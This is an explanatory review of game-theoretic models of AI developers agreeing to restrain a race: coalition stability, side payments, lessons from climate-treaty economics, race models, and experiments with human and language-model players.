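### Payoffs for every possible grouping

In 1963 the mathematicians Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed the *partition function*, which gives a coalition a separate worth for each way the outsiders might group themselves. For six developers it has 674 entries, compared with 63 in a characteristic function.

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, gives an example with three players who contribute to a public good. Each wants to contribute less when the others contribute more.

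| Agreement | Players 1 and 2 together | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.438 | 1.313 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 0.861 | 0.472 | 1.333 |
| All three | 0.900 | 0.450 | 1.350 |

Players 1 and 2 lose by signing a pact, even though the pact raises the total, because player 3 responds by cutting its contribution from ¼ to ⅙. If safety works the same way, a third developer may become less careful when two others agree to be more careful.

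If developers cannot pay each other, a feasible set has to replace each number, as with the characteristic function.

### What the others do when someone leaves

To decide whether a coalition would block an agreement, a modeller now has to assume how outsiders would react. Three versions of the core make different assumptions:

- In the *alpha core*, a coalition blocks an agreement only if it has a plan that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do.
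- In the *beta core*, a coalition blocks if it has a good reply to everything the outsiders might do, as if it could see their move first.
- In the *gamma core*, a coalition expects the outsiders to split up and each do what is best for itself.

The difference between alpha and beta matters when a coalition has to guess what the others will do. Suppose a developer gets 2 from an accord. If it leaves, the others will go after either its business customers or its consumers, and it can defend only one market. It gets 3 if it defends the right one and 1 if it does not. Under the alpha assumption it stays, because no plan guarantees it more than 1. Under the beta assumption it leaves, because it can choose its defense knowing which market the others will attack, and so get 3.

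Suppose that any of the six developers that races can also drop its basic safeguards, and that doing so lowers every developer's payoff by 0.5, including its own. The table shows what happens if one developer leaves an agreement by all six to restrain themselves.

| Reaction of the other five | Leaver's payoff | Payoff of each of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Race and drop basic safeguards (alpha and beta) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
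| Race, each for itself (gamma) | 0 | 0 |
| Keep restraining | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The leaver gives up 1.4, so it gains only if the others keep restraining. Universal restraint is therefore in all three cores.

However, the reactions that deter a developer from leaving are hard to believe, because each of the other five would have to give up 1.0 to punish it by racing. The alpha assumption is least plausible when racing also endangers the racer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a firm that speeds up to punish its rival also puts its own profits at risk. The alpha core can also make an unfair agreement look stable. A developer that got −1 from an agreement might stay for fear of getting −2.5, even though it would do better in an ordinary race.

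Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, propose counting only credible reactions, meaning those that leave the outsiders no worse off than they were originally. That standard is too strict here because once one developer has left, the other five can get at most 1.0 each, down from 1.4, so no reaction would qualify.

The gamma assumption is more believable for a small agreement. If three developers restrain and one leaves, the remaining two would each get 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 by continuing to restrain, so they would race anyway. The assumption is much less believable for a large agreement. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens used it to argue that a climate treaty including every country could last, because any departure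 would make the whole treaty collapse. A treaty could include a clause ending it if any member left, but after a departure the remaining members would all want to ignore that clause.

### Leaving and joining one at a time

Most models of climate treaties assume that if one member leaves, the others stay together. An agreement is *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining, assuming nobody else joins or leaves. The members choose their actions jointly, so after a departure they keep restraining themselves only if that is still better for them than racing. Economists first used these two conditions in 1983 to study cartels. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied them to environmental treaties in 1993, as did Scott Barrett in 1994.

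| Developers restraining | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.4 | – | 2.0 |

Only the agreement of three is stable. Its members stay because the other two would race if one left, and outsiders don't join because their payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. In larger agreements, a member can leave and rely on the rest to continue, since they would still gain from restraint. The stable agreement yields a total payoff of 4.2, half of what universal restraint would yield.

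Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a game of this form to show that the agreements everyone joins achieve little. The table varies the benefit of restraint for the six developers.

| Benefit of each restraint to each developer | Size of the stable agreement | Total gain from it | Total gain if all six restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
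| 0.40 | 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |

When restraint does little good, none of the six developers gains unless all of them take part, so any developer that leaves ends the agreement. When restraint does a lot of good, two developers gain by restraining even if the other four race, and those four have no reason to join.

Better enforcement would not enlarge the agreement. Barrett assumes in part of the analysis that countries always keep the promises they sign, and finds that this makes little or no difference to how many sign. A member that cheats can do no worse than behave as it would after leaving, so a punishment that deters members from leaving also deters cheating, provided the others notice it.

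### Looking further ahead

In Ray and Vohra's theory of *equilibrium binding agreements* (1997), a group that breaks away from an agreement expects further splits, but only those that would benefit whoever makes them. This lies between assuming that everyone else carries on and assuming that the agreement collapses. The modeller starts with every developer alone and works up to larger coalitions, checking at each stage whether any group would gain by leaving once all later splits have taken place.

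Foresight changes the result for the six developers. If one leaves the full agreement, the remaining five will not stay together, because a member would also gain by leaving them. Departures stop when three developers still exercise restraint, and the first to leave then gets 1.2. This is less than the 1.4 it gets by staying, so a developer with foresight does not leave, and universal restraint is stable.

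That conclusion depends on the later departures coming quickly. While the other five continue to restrain themselves, the leaver gets 2.0 instead of 1.4, and an impatient developer may decide that a year or two of the higher payoff is worth the eventual loss. In AI, a lead of a year or two could also be decisive.

The theory also allows more than one agreement, which most treaty models do not. When three of six developers restrain, the other three get 1.2 each, but if those three signed a second pact among themselves, all six would restrain and each would get 1.4. Both pacts would be stable, because if a developer left either one, its two partners would race and it would end up with 1.2. The usual conditions do not cover this possibility because they apply to one developer's move at a time. A second pact does not work for every number of developers, however. With five, the two outsiders would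 get 1.2 each by racing and only 1.0 by signing a pact of their own.

Heitzig studies a process in this tradition in which groups can repeatedly sign agreements, merge them into wider ones and cancel them. Once an agreement covers everyone, it lasts, even if any single member can cancel it. With three players, the process always reaches such an agreement. With four or more, it is unknown whether the players might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever. More patient players are no more likely to reach a full agreement, because they lose less from delay and can hold out for better terms.

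Heitzig's results are of limited reassurance to developers that cannot pay each other. The model assumes unlimited side payments, and Heitzig notes that without them a full agreement would still last, but much of the argument that the players will reach one fails. The model also leaves out the case in which one member withdraws and the others stay coordinated, and that prospect is what tempts a developer to leave the agreement of six.

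### One developer that cares much more

Suppose that one of the six, A, gains 1.2 from each developer's restraint, while the other five still gain 0.4. A gains more from its own restraint than the cost of 1, so it restrains itself whatever the others do. Economists call an actor like this a *privileged group*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the term to great powers that might provide some AI safety for their own benefit.

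The other five can count on A's restraint, which gives each of them 0.4. If three of them also restrain, each of the three gets 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6. None of the three leaves, because the other two would then do better by racing, and the leaver would fall back to 0.4. The last two developers stay out because they get 1.6 each, and either would get only 1.0 by joining.

A's caution gives it no leverage over those two, since it cannot credibly threaten to race. Even if A could bind itself to race when anyone left an agreement of all six, the threat would not be enough. A developer that left would get 1.6 instead of 2.0, which is still more than the 1.4 it would get by staying.

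A payment would work better. Each of the other developers loses 1 by exercising restraint and gets 0.4 back, so any payment above 0.6 makes restraint worthwhile, whatever the rest do. Each developer's restraint is worth 1.2 to A. The table uses a payment of 0.6, though A would have to offer slightly more.

| Arrangement | Developers restraining | A gets | The other five get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
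| A restrains alone | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 each | 2.2 |
| Three others join, no payments | 4 | 3.8 | 0.6 for three, 1.6 for two | 8.8 |
| A pays all five | 6 | 3.2 | 2.0 each | 13.2 |
| A pays only the two outsiders | 6 | 5.0 | 1.4 for three, 2.0 for two | 13.2 |

A can get everyone to restrain by paying all five, and it would still be far better off than if it restrained alone. But it would be slightly worse off than with the unpaid agreement of four, because it would be paying three developers for something they would have done for free.

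A would much rather pay only the two outsiders. The other three might accept this, since if one of them left, its partners would race and it would get 1.2 instead of 1.4. But they would also see the two outsiders getting 2.0, and might leave in the hope of being paid too. If all five hold out, A may be worse off than if payments had remained impossible. Its competitors gain either way, and the total also rises.

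Without payments, the six developers with unequal concerns lose 4.4 of a possible 13.2. Banning payments causes no such loss when all six are identical. Each then values another's restraint at 0.4, so none would pay the 0.6 needed to secure it. Sharing the gains of a full agreement would not keep everyone in it either, because each could get 2.0 by leaving. Together they would need 12 to stay, and universal restraint gives them only 8.4.

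Identical developers could use payments if some of them first gave up the right to leave. Three committed developers could pay the other three enough to bring them up to 2.0 each and still keep 0.8 each, more than the 0.2 they get in an agreement of three. Carraro and Siniscalco found that commitment can enlarge a treaty among identical countries in this way. But every developer would prefer to be one of the three that receive payments.

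### What treaty models find

In the standard models with identical countries and no side payments, only two or three countries sign an agreement. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis that, for a common type of cost and benefit function, at most four countries sign, however many there are. In *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries*, Dong surveys the literature and concludes that side payments hardly help identical countries but often help unequal ones.

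Whether payments can enlarge an agreement depends on how the countries differ. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) analyses two types of country, using a model in which at most three countries would sign if all were identical. Without payments, differences between the types barely change that number. If the countries differ only in what it costs them to cut emissions, payments do not help much either, because each new member makes leaving more attractive to the others without adding enough money to keep them.

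If the countries differ in how much pollution harms them, payments can support a much larger treaty, and the greater the difference, the larger the treaty. Only one or two badly harmed countries pay. The six-developer example suggests a reason. A single payer has to value another developer's restraint at more than 0.6, while several payers with smaller stakes would each leave the others to pay. This implies that payments between AI developers would be most useful if one or two of them feared a catastrophe far more than the rest did.

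Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge also describe a model by Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider in which the prospect of payment leads fewer countries to join the treaty, because countries that would have joined without payment wait for an offer. They attribute this result to an unusual assumption about the social cost of not signing. Still, A faces the same problem with the three developers that would have exercised restraint without payment.

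Grabisch and colleagues study four countries, three that suffer from pollution and one that does not. Countries join or leave one at a time, and they always end up with a treaty between two of the three vulnerable countries. The fourth would lose 1.42 by staying in a treaty of all four, about a third of what it earns alone. The vulnerable countries cannot make up this loss and still keep all four in the treaty, because the payoffs under the full treaty total 27.8, and it would take 29.0 to give each country what it would get by leaving while the others continued.

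A penalty of at least 1.42 for leaving makes the full treaty stable, but the countries usually fail to reach it. They reach it only if the country that does not suffer from pollution moves first, which has a 19 percent probability. Otherwise two vulnerable countries sign first and no other country wants to join them, and a penalty for leaving does nothing to attract countries that never signed.

*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) offers the most realistic comparison of treaties with and without payments. Its model divides the world into 12 regions and is fitted to economic and climate projections. In one version, members use payments to divide their joint payoff according to the Shapley value, and in the other they make no payments. The two versions perform similarly while temperatures are low. As warming approaches 2°C, where the model introduces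 a risk of sudden and lasting damage, payments support a larger and longer-lasting coalition.

The threat of sudden damage also causes some members to leave the coalition. It gives every region a reason to cut emissions, but it also makes the coalition's cuts more valuable to outsiders. In the main version with payments, India leaves in about 2046, when the threat begins, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after the damage occurs. A growing danger therefore does not guarantee more cooperation, even when the parties can pay each other.

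### How developers differ from countries

An agreement among three of the five or six leading AI developers would include at least half of them, though the rest could still cause a catastrophe. A climate treaty among three of the world's nearly 200 countries, by contrast, would achieve little.

Small numbers also make it easier to find partners and notice violations, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues, but developers would still have to pay to set up and verify each deal. Partial agreements can also achieve less than their membership suggests. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the spending they all depend on. Members of a pact cut automation only enough to account for the harm they do to one another. If three of six firms sign, each makes 40 percent of the cut that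 a full agreement would require, so the industry makes a fifth of the full cut.

Firms also operate under governments, whereas countries do not, so Barrett warns against applying the treaty model to firms. A court can enforce a contract between firms if their cooperation is legal, but they may be unable to negotiate openly if it is illegal. Legality alone would not bring in the two developers that get 1.6 by staying outside A's agreement, since nobody has to sign a contract. But a government can compel a company to take part.

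In these models, competition for customers makes staying outside an agreement more attractive for a developer than for a country. A country outside a climate treaty still gets cleaner air, while a developer outside a slowdown gets the safety benefit and may also win its rivals' customers. If racing raised a developer's payoff by 0.3 whenever three others showed restraint, those three would have to be willing to hold back while a competitor took their business.

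The prospect of a catastrophe could make an agreement more or less stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers AI agreements between states, argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the probability of catastrophe, because a state that abandons it then loses more. Cai and colleagues find the opposite for climate. The main difference is what happens after a member leaves. The AI model has only two sides, so the race starts again when one defects. In the climate model, the remaining members continue to cut emissions, so the region that leaves keeps much of the protection.

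When there are only a few developers, the result depends on whether one departure would bring the danger back. Suppose there are six, avoiding a catastrophe is worth 2.4 to each, and everyone knows that at least four must show restraint to avoid it. An agreement of four is then stable and prevents the catastrophe. Each member gets 1.4, and any member that left would get 0 because the catastrophe would follow.

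Now suppose nobody knows how many developers must show restraint to avoid a catastrophe, and every number from one to six seems equally likely. Each additional developer that shows restraint then raises the chance of avoiding the catastrophe by one sixth, which is worth 0.4 to each developer. This is the original example, in which a single agreement keeps only three members and has an even chance of preventing the catastrophe.

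## Models and experiments on AI races without payments

Treaty models are mostly about who would sign an agreement. AI developers can also watch each other and change speed at any time, so one may go slowly because it expects that speeding up would make its rival speed up too. Researchers use models of AI races to study whether that expectation can replace both payments and enforceable contracts.

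Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The models published in 2026 reach different conclusions about whether restraint can last, largely because they rest on different assumptions about how developers can respond to each other and what the loser of a race has left.

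### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. The less capable firm adds no danger.

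Before a disaster, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂),

where *A*₁ is its own capability and *A*₂ is its rival's. Progress by firm 1 raises its profit at rate *α*, and progress by its rival lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. Each firm maximises the profits it expects before a disaster ends them, discounted at rate *r*.

For example, let *α* = 0.4, *β* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, with time in years. If two equally capable firms both race, each gains 40 percent a year from its own progress and loses 20 percent from its rival's, so profits grow by 20 percent. If both pace, meaning they advance only as fast as the safety threshold, profits grow by 10 percent and there is no risk.

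A race therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth but exposes both firms to a disaster. If the risk changes during the race, the two are hard to compare. Fudenberg and Koh solve this with the *effective hazard*, the constant risk that would make a permanent race worth as much as the actual one. If *R* is the value of a race that starts at the threshold, as a multiple of initial annual profit, the effective hazard is

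*h* = 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*).

Both firms prefer pacing to racing if *h* is greater than the extra growth from racing, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 10 percent a year in the example.

### Three levels of risk

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing its own. The table shows which equilibria exist at three levels of risk when the firms start even with each other and at the safety threshold. The values are in years of initial profit.

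| Effective hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing only |

At a 5 percent annual risk of disaster, each firm would rather race than pace, so neither permanent pacing nor a promise of it is credible. The firms race even though a disaster is more likely than not within 14 years.

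When the risk is 15 percent, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. If a leading firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, or 20 percentage points of growth, and avoids the 15 percent risk only until the rival catches up. Racing is therefore the best response to a rival that always races. But each firm will pace if it expects the other to respond in kind.

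Above 20 percent, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, the firms keep pacing under the threat that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium at that level of risk. With two firms, once one has moved ahead, the other's restraint no longer makes anyone safer. In the six-developer example, by contrast, the remaining five would rather continue to restrain themselves than punish the one that left.

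Faster progress in safety helps. If *g* rises to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall from 10 and 20 percent to 5 and 10 percent, because racing then adds less growth. But if the risk is proportional to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, because a race then widens the gap very slowly.

The firms also have to start pacing early enough. A firm that has already passed the safety threshold remains dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With a constant 15 percent hazard, two evenly matched firms would wait if safety needed less than about a year to catch up, and race otherwise. With a 25 percent hazard, they would wait up to about two years. If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to let the other catch up, and it may refuse if the wait is long.

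### Why profit can be enough

Firms in this model hold back because a disaster would end their own profits, and they ignore its effects on the rest of society. A 15 percent annual risk of disaster reduces the value of future profits in the same way as adding 15 percentage points to the discount rate, a large loss to accept for growing 10 percentage points faster.

Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they also counted some of society's losses. But the model does not show that profit-seeking firms stop at a level of risk the public would accept. In the example, the firms accept any annual risk below 10 percent.

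The model also makes simplifying assumptions that favour restraint. It has only two firms, and the safety threshold rises at the same rate however little they spend on it. Both firms know the risk, so they can slow down together without first agreeing on how dangerous the technology is.

### Hidden progress and mistrust

In another version of the model, a firm keeps a new capability internal for a fixed time before releasing it. The capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after release. Because the rival can respond only to progress it can see, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before the rival responds.

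In the example, at a constant hazard of 15 percent, pacing remains an equilibrium if a developer takes up to about three years to notice that its rival has sped up. The limit falls to about one year at 12 percent and six months at 11 percent. Above 20 percent, pacing is an equilibrium with any delay, because a developer does not benefit from speeding up even if its rival never notices. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models can shorten the delay. With any delay, however, racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, although under a less demanding definition of equilibrium.

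*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, considers firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. It opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed. In the model, if both firms are rational and each sees immediately when the other stops, they stop rather than race forever. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain.

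Doubt about the rival has a similar effect. Suppose each firm thinks the other might never stop, whatever the danger. In the simplest case, the firms always race to disaster if they trust each other too little. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or never stop. With high trust, two rational firms will probably stop.

Better monitoring does not always help. At moderate trust, it can encourage a firm to wait until it sees its rival stop, because the firm now loses less by waiting. If both firms do this, neither stops first. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when monitoring is fast enough to remove the benefit of waiting.

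### Firms that choose only once

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe.

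If the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

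For example, suppose the winner gains 10 if AGI is safe and every firm loses 12 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is one half, winning is worth 5 − 6 = −1 on average and losing is worth −6. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the one that does.

Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk makes firms hold back, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race into a venture they expect to lose from. The main reason is that the latter firms divide their resources only once, so they cannot slow down on condition that others do or speed up to punish them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do both. Assuming that firms can respond to each other in this way is more realistic for a few developers that observe each other closely, but less so if much of the progress is secret or a single lead could decide the race.

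The number of firms matters less if they all have complete information. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that rational firms stop in time also applies to larger groups, since each firm can see the others stop. It is much less plausible that a dozen firms in several countries would all have that information.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down as well, even without a contract, which can leave all of them better off. Gan is less optimistic about what one laboratory can achieve alone. In Gan's scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three limit their research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one adopts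 the limit, its rivals slow only part of the way.

Gan also identifies a payment-free way to remove the reason for racing. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and any laboratory that sped up would move all of them closer to danger. In the model, the laboratories then choose the same pace as under the common limit. But real laboratories would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

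*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, because being first is an advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from their rivals' experience. Firms have this reason to wait only if a rival's failure would leave them able to learn from it.

### States and a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether two states could each find it in their own interest to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically important tasks. Each state chooses once whether to pause or race, and a race has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose *C*, which may be much larger than 1. The model also includes the capability gap between the states, the advantage of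 winning, and uncertainty about who would succeed.

As a rough calculation of how the choice depends on *C*, suppose two evenly matched states compete for a prize that leaves the loser with nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races alone and is sure to win, it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so it prefers to pause if *C* is above about 2.3. If racing gives it only a 75 percent chance of winning, that threshold falls to about 1.2, so uncertainty about winning can make a moratorium easier to sustain.

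Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations, three of which resemble the results for two firms.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Similar case in Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | High risk |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Intermediate risk |
| Preemption | Both race | Low risk |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | None |

In Subversion, the trailing state sees a chance to overtake a cautious leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower also races while the leader waits, but this does no harm. The follower adds no danger before it catches up, and then it has a reason to slow down too.

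The models also make different predictions about close races. Roussel and colleagues find racing most likely when the states are almost level, since a small sprint could then decide the outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, level firms can pace together because a small lead adds only a little profit.

This difference also explains why the states need to fear a catastrophe more than the firms do. A firm that falls behind still has a business to lose. If the loser of a race between states gets nothing, a catastrophe has to be considerably worse than defeat to deter a state from racing. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage from winning makes a pause easier to sustain. They see limited but growing room for a moratorium, citing surveys and expert statements as signs that people now take the danger more seriously. However, public concern does not show what a government would sacrifice.

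States may have worse options than racing, such as sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study of the United States and China, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both countries choose to sabotage each other. The option to sabotage could undermine a moratorium even if neither country wanted to race.

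### A developer that never races

A developer with an absolute concern for safety might refuse to pass the safety threshold whatever its rival does. None of these papers analyses a negotiation with such a developer, but one can infer from their assumptions how a rival would respond.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's refusal to race can make matters worse by removing its rival's reason to hold back. At an effective hazard of 15 percent, a commercial firm that faces another commercial firm can be persuaded to pace, because pacing is worth 5 and a mutual race only 4. If its rival will never race, the firm races, because racing alone is worth 6.7 and provokes no response. In general, an ordinary rival can deter a race once the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 10 percent here. Against a rival that never races, the commercial firm holds back only when the hazard exceeds (1 −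 *g*)*α*, or 20 percent.

The result depends on what absolute concern means. A developer that only wants to minimise the probability of disaster could still threaten to race if its rival pulls ahead. Only the most capable firm creates danger in this model, so catching up would add none. The threat is therefore consistent with putting safety first, and it may prevent the race. The developer could not consistently make this threat if it had a strict rule against building a dangerous AI system, or if every laboratory at the frontier added to the danger, as Gan more realistically assumes.

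Refusal works better in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, so no firm can punish another by starting again. If a cautious firm stops at the outset, its rival continues only as far as a monopolist would. That stopping point is the lowest level of capability in any equilibrium of the model, though it may still be dangerous.

In Roussel and colleagues' Trust situation, each state wants to pause if the other does, and races only because it fears being left behind. If one state considers a catastrophe so costly that it will certainly pause, the other can safely pause too. In their Subversion situation, the same certainty gives the weaker state a reason to race.

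Unconditional caution therefore helps with a rival that races out of fear, but not with one that holds back only because it fears retaliation. A developer known never to cut corners on safety could slow the whole industry if firms respond to a credible commitment as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict.

### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how pairs of people behave when they play competing companies in a race. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

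Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or shared them in a tie.

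At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows what two players would expect to earn in an average race, and how often the 338 participants in the main analysis chose unsafe development from the second round on.

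| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose safe | Points each if both always choose unsafe | Actual share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

With a 10 percent maximum, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so players have little reason to hold back. With a 90 percent maximum, two players who both race lose almost everything they could have earned, yet participants still chose to race more than half the time.

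Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, which chose unsafe development significantly more often than the other groups.

A rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. In an analysis not planned in advance, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. This fits the idea that each side's restraint depends on the other's.

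The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen safe development, each additional step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. After a player's own unsafe choice, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of another.

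The design may also encourage players who are behind to take risks. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so unsafe choices do no harm to a player who still loses. A catastrophe in the real AI industry would harm the losers too, and this shared harm is the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The experiment tests how people respond to competition and private risk, but not whether a shared danger would make them cooperate. The players also could not make an agreement.

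In this game, a player that develops safely whatever its opponent does can lose most of its earnings if the opponent chooses unsafe development even once. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the opponent makes one unsafe choice. The opponent wins the prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, so its expected earnings rise from 59 to about 99. The safe player's earnings fall from 59 to less than 9.

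Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When selection was strong, always choosing safe development did not dominate at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent risk, the most successful strategy was to start safely and then copy the opponent's last move. At 60 percent, it was to start unsafely and then copy, and at 10 percent, to always choose unsafe development.

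### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-player race with language models as the players. They recorded the choices of 60 players for each of seven models and compared the first five rounds with the human data.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
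| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and the models differed more in their sequences of moves than in their averages. The researchers sorted the players' sequences into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into just three, all mostly safe. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but more than half of its sequences matched none of the 11 patterns.

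The models also reacted to different things. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the distance between the players, and the choices of two of the Gemini models depended more on the level of risk. Replacing one model with another could therefore change whether a threat to race had any effect.

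A model's choices do not show that it understands the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly in 97 percent of cases, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race in only 22 percent and calculated expected payoffs in 17 percent. When the researchers told it the consequences of each move for the current round, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the game had not changed. Larger models may understand the race much better, but the researchers did not give them the same test.

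In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect on how often players chose unsafe development. With no assigned personality, GPT-5-nano chose it in 20 percent of cases when leading and 33 percent when last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it did so in 63 percent of cases when leading and 50 percent when last.

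## Concessions that can replace money

In the race models, firms hold back because they expect their rivals to respond in kind. This works only if each firm prefers a joint slowdown to a race. The commercial developer C prefers a race, since it gets 10 from a race and 7 from a slowdown. If the cautious developer A cannot pay C to accept the slowdown, it has to offer something else C wants.

### Lotteries and taking turns

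In the example with three developers and no payments, every agreement has some pair that would leave it. Suppose the three draft a second agreement, worth 1.4 to A, 5 to B and 2.9 to C. A and C would leave it for their own pact, which is worth 2 to A and 3 to C. But the three developers could apply the first agreement half the time and the second the other half.

| Agreement | A | B | C | Pair that would leave |
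|---|---|---|---|---|
| First accord | 5 | 1.9 | 1 | B and C |
| Second accord | 1.4 | 5 | 2.9 | A and C |
| Each accord half the time | 3.2 | 3.45 | 1.95 | None |

No pact gives A or B more than 3, so neither has a reason to leave the mixture. C would gain by leaving, but it cannot find a partner. The split need not be equal, since no pair can beat the mixture as long as the first accord applies between about 17 and 64 percent of the time.

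These averages matter only until the developers know which accord applies. If a coin toss selects the first, B and C would again rather leave for their own pact, which is worth 3 to B and 2 to C, so all three developers have to be bound to whichever accord applies.

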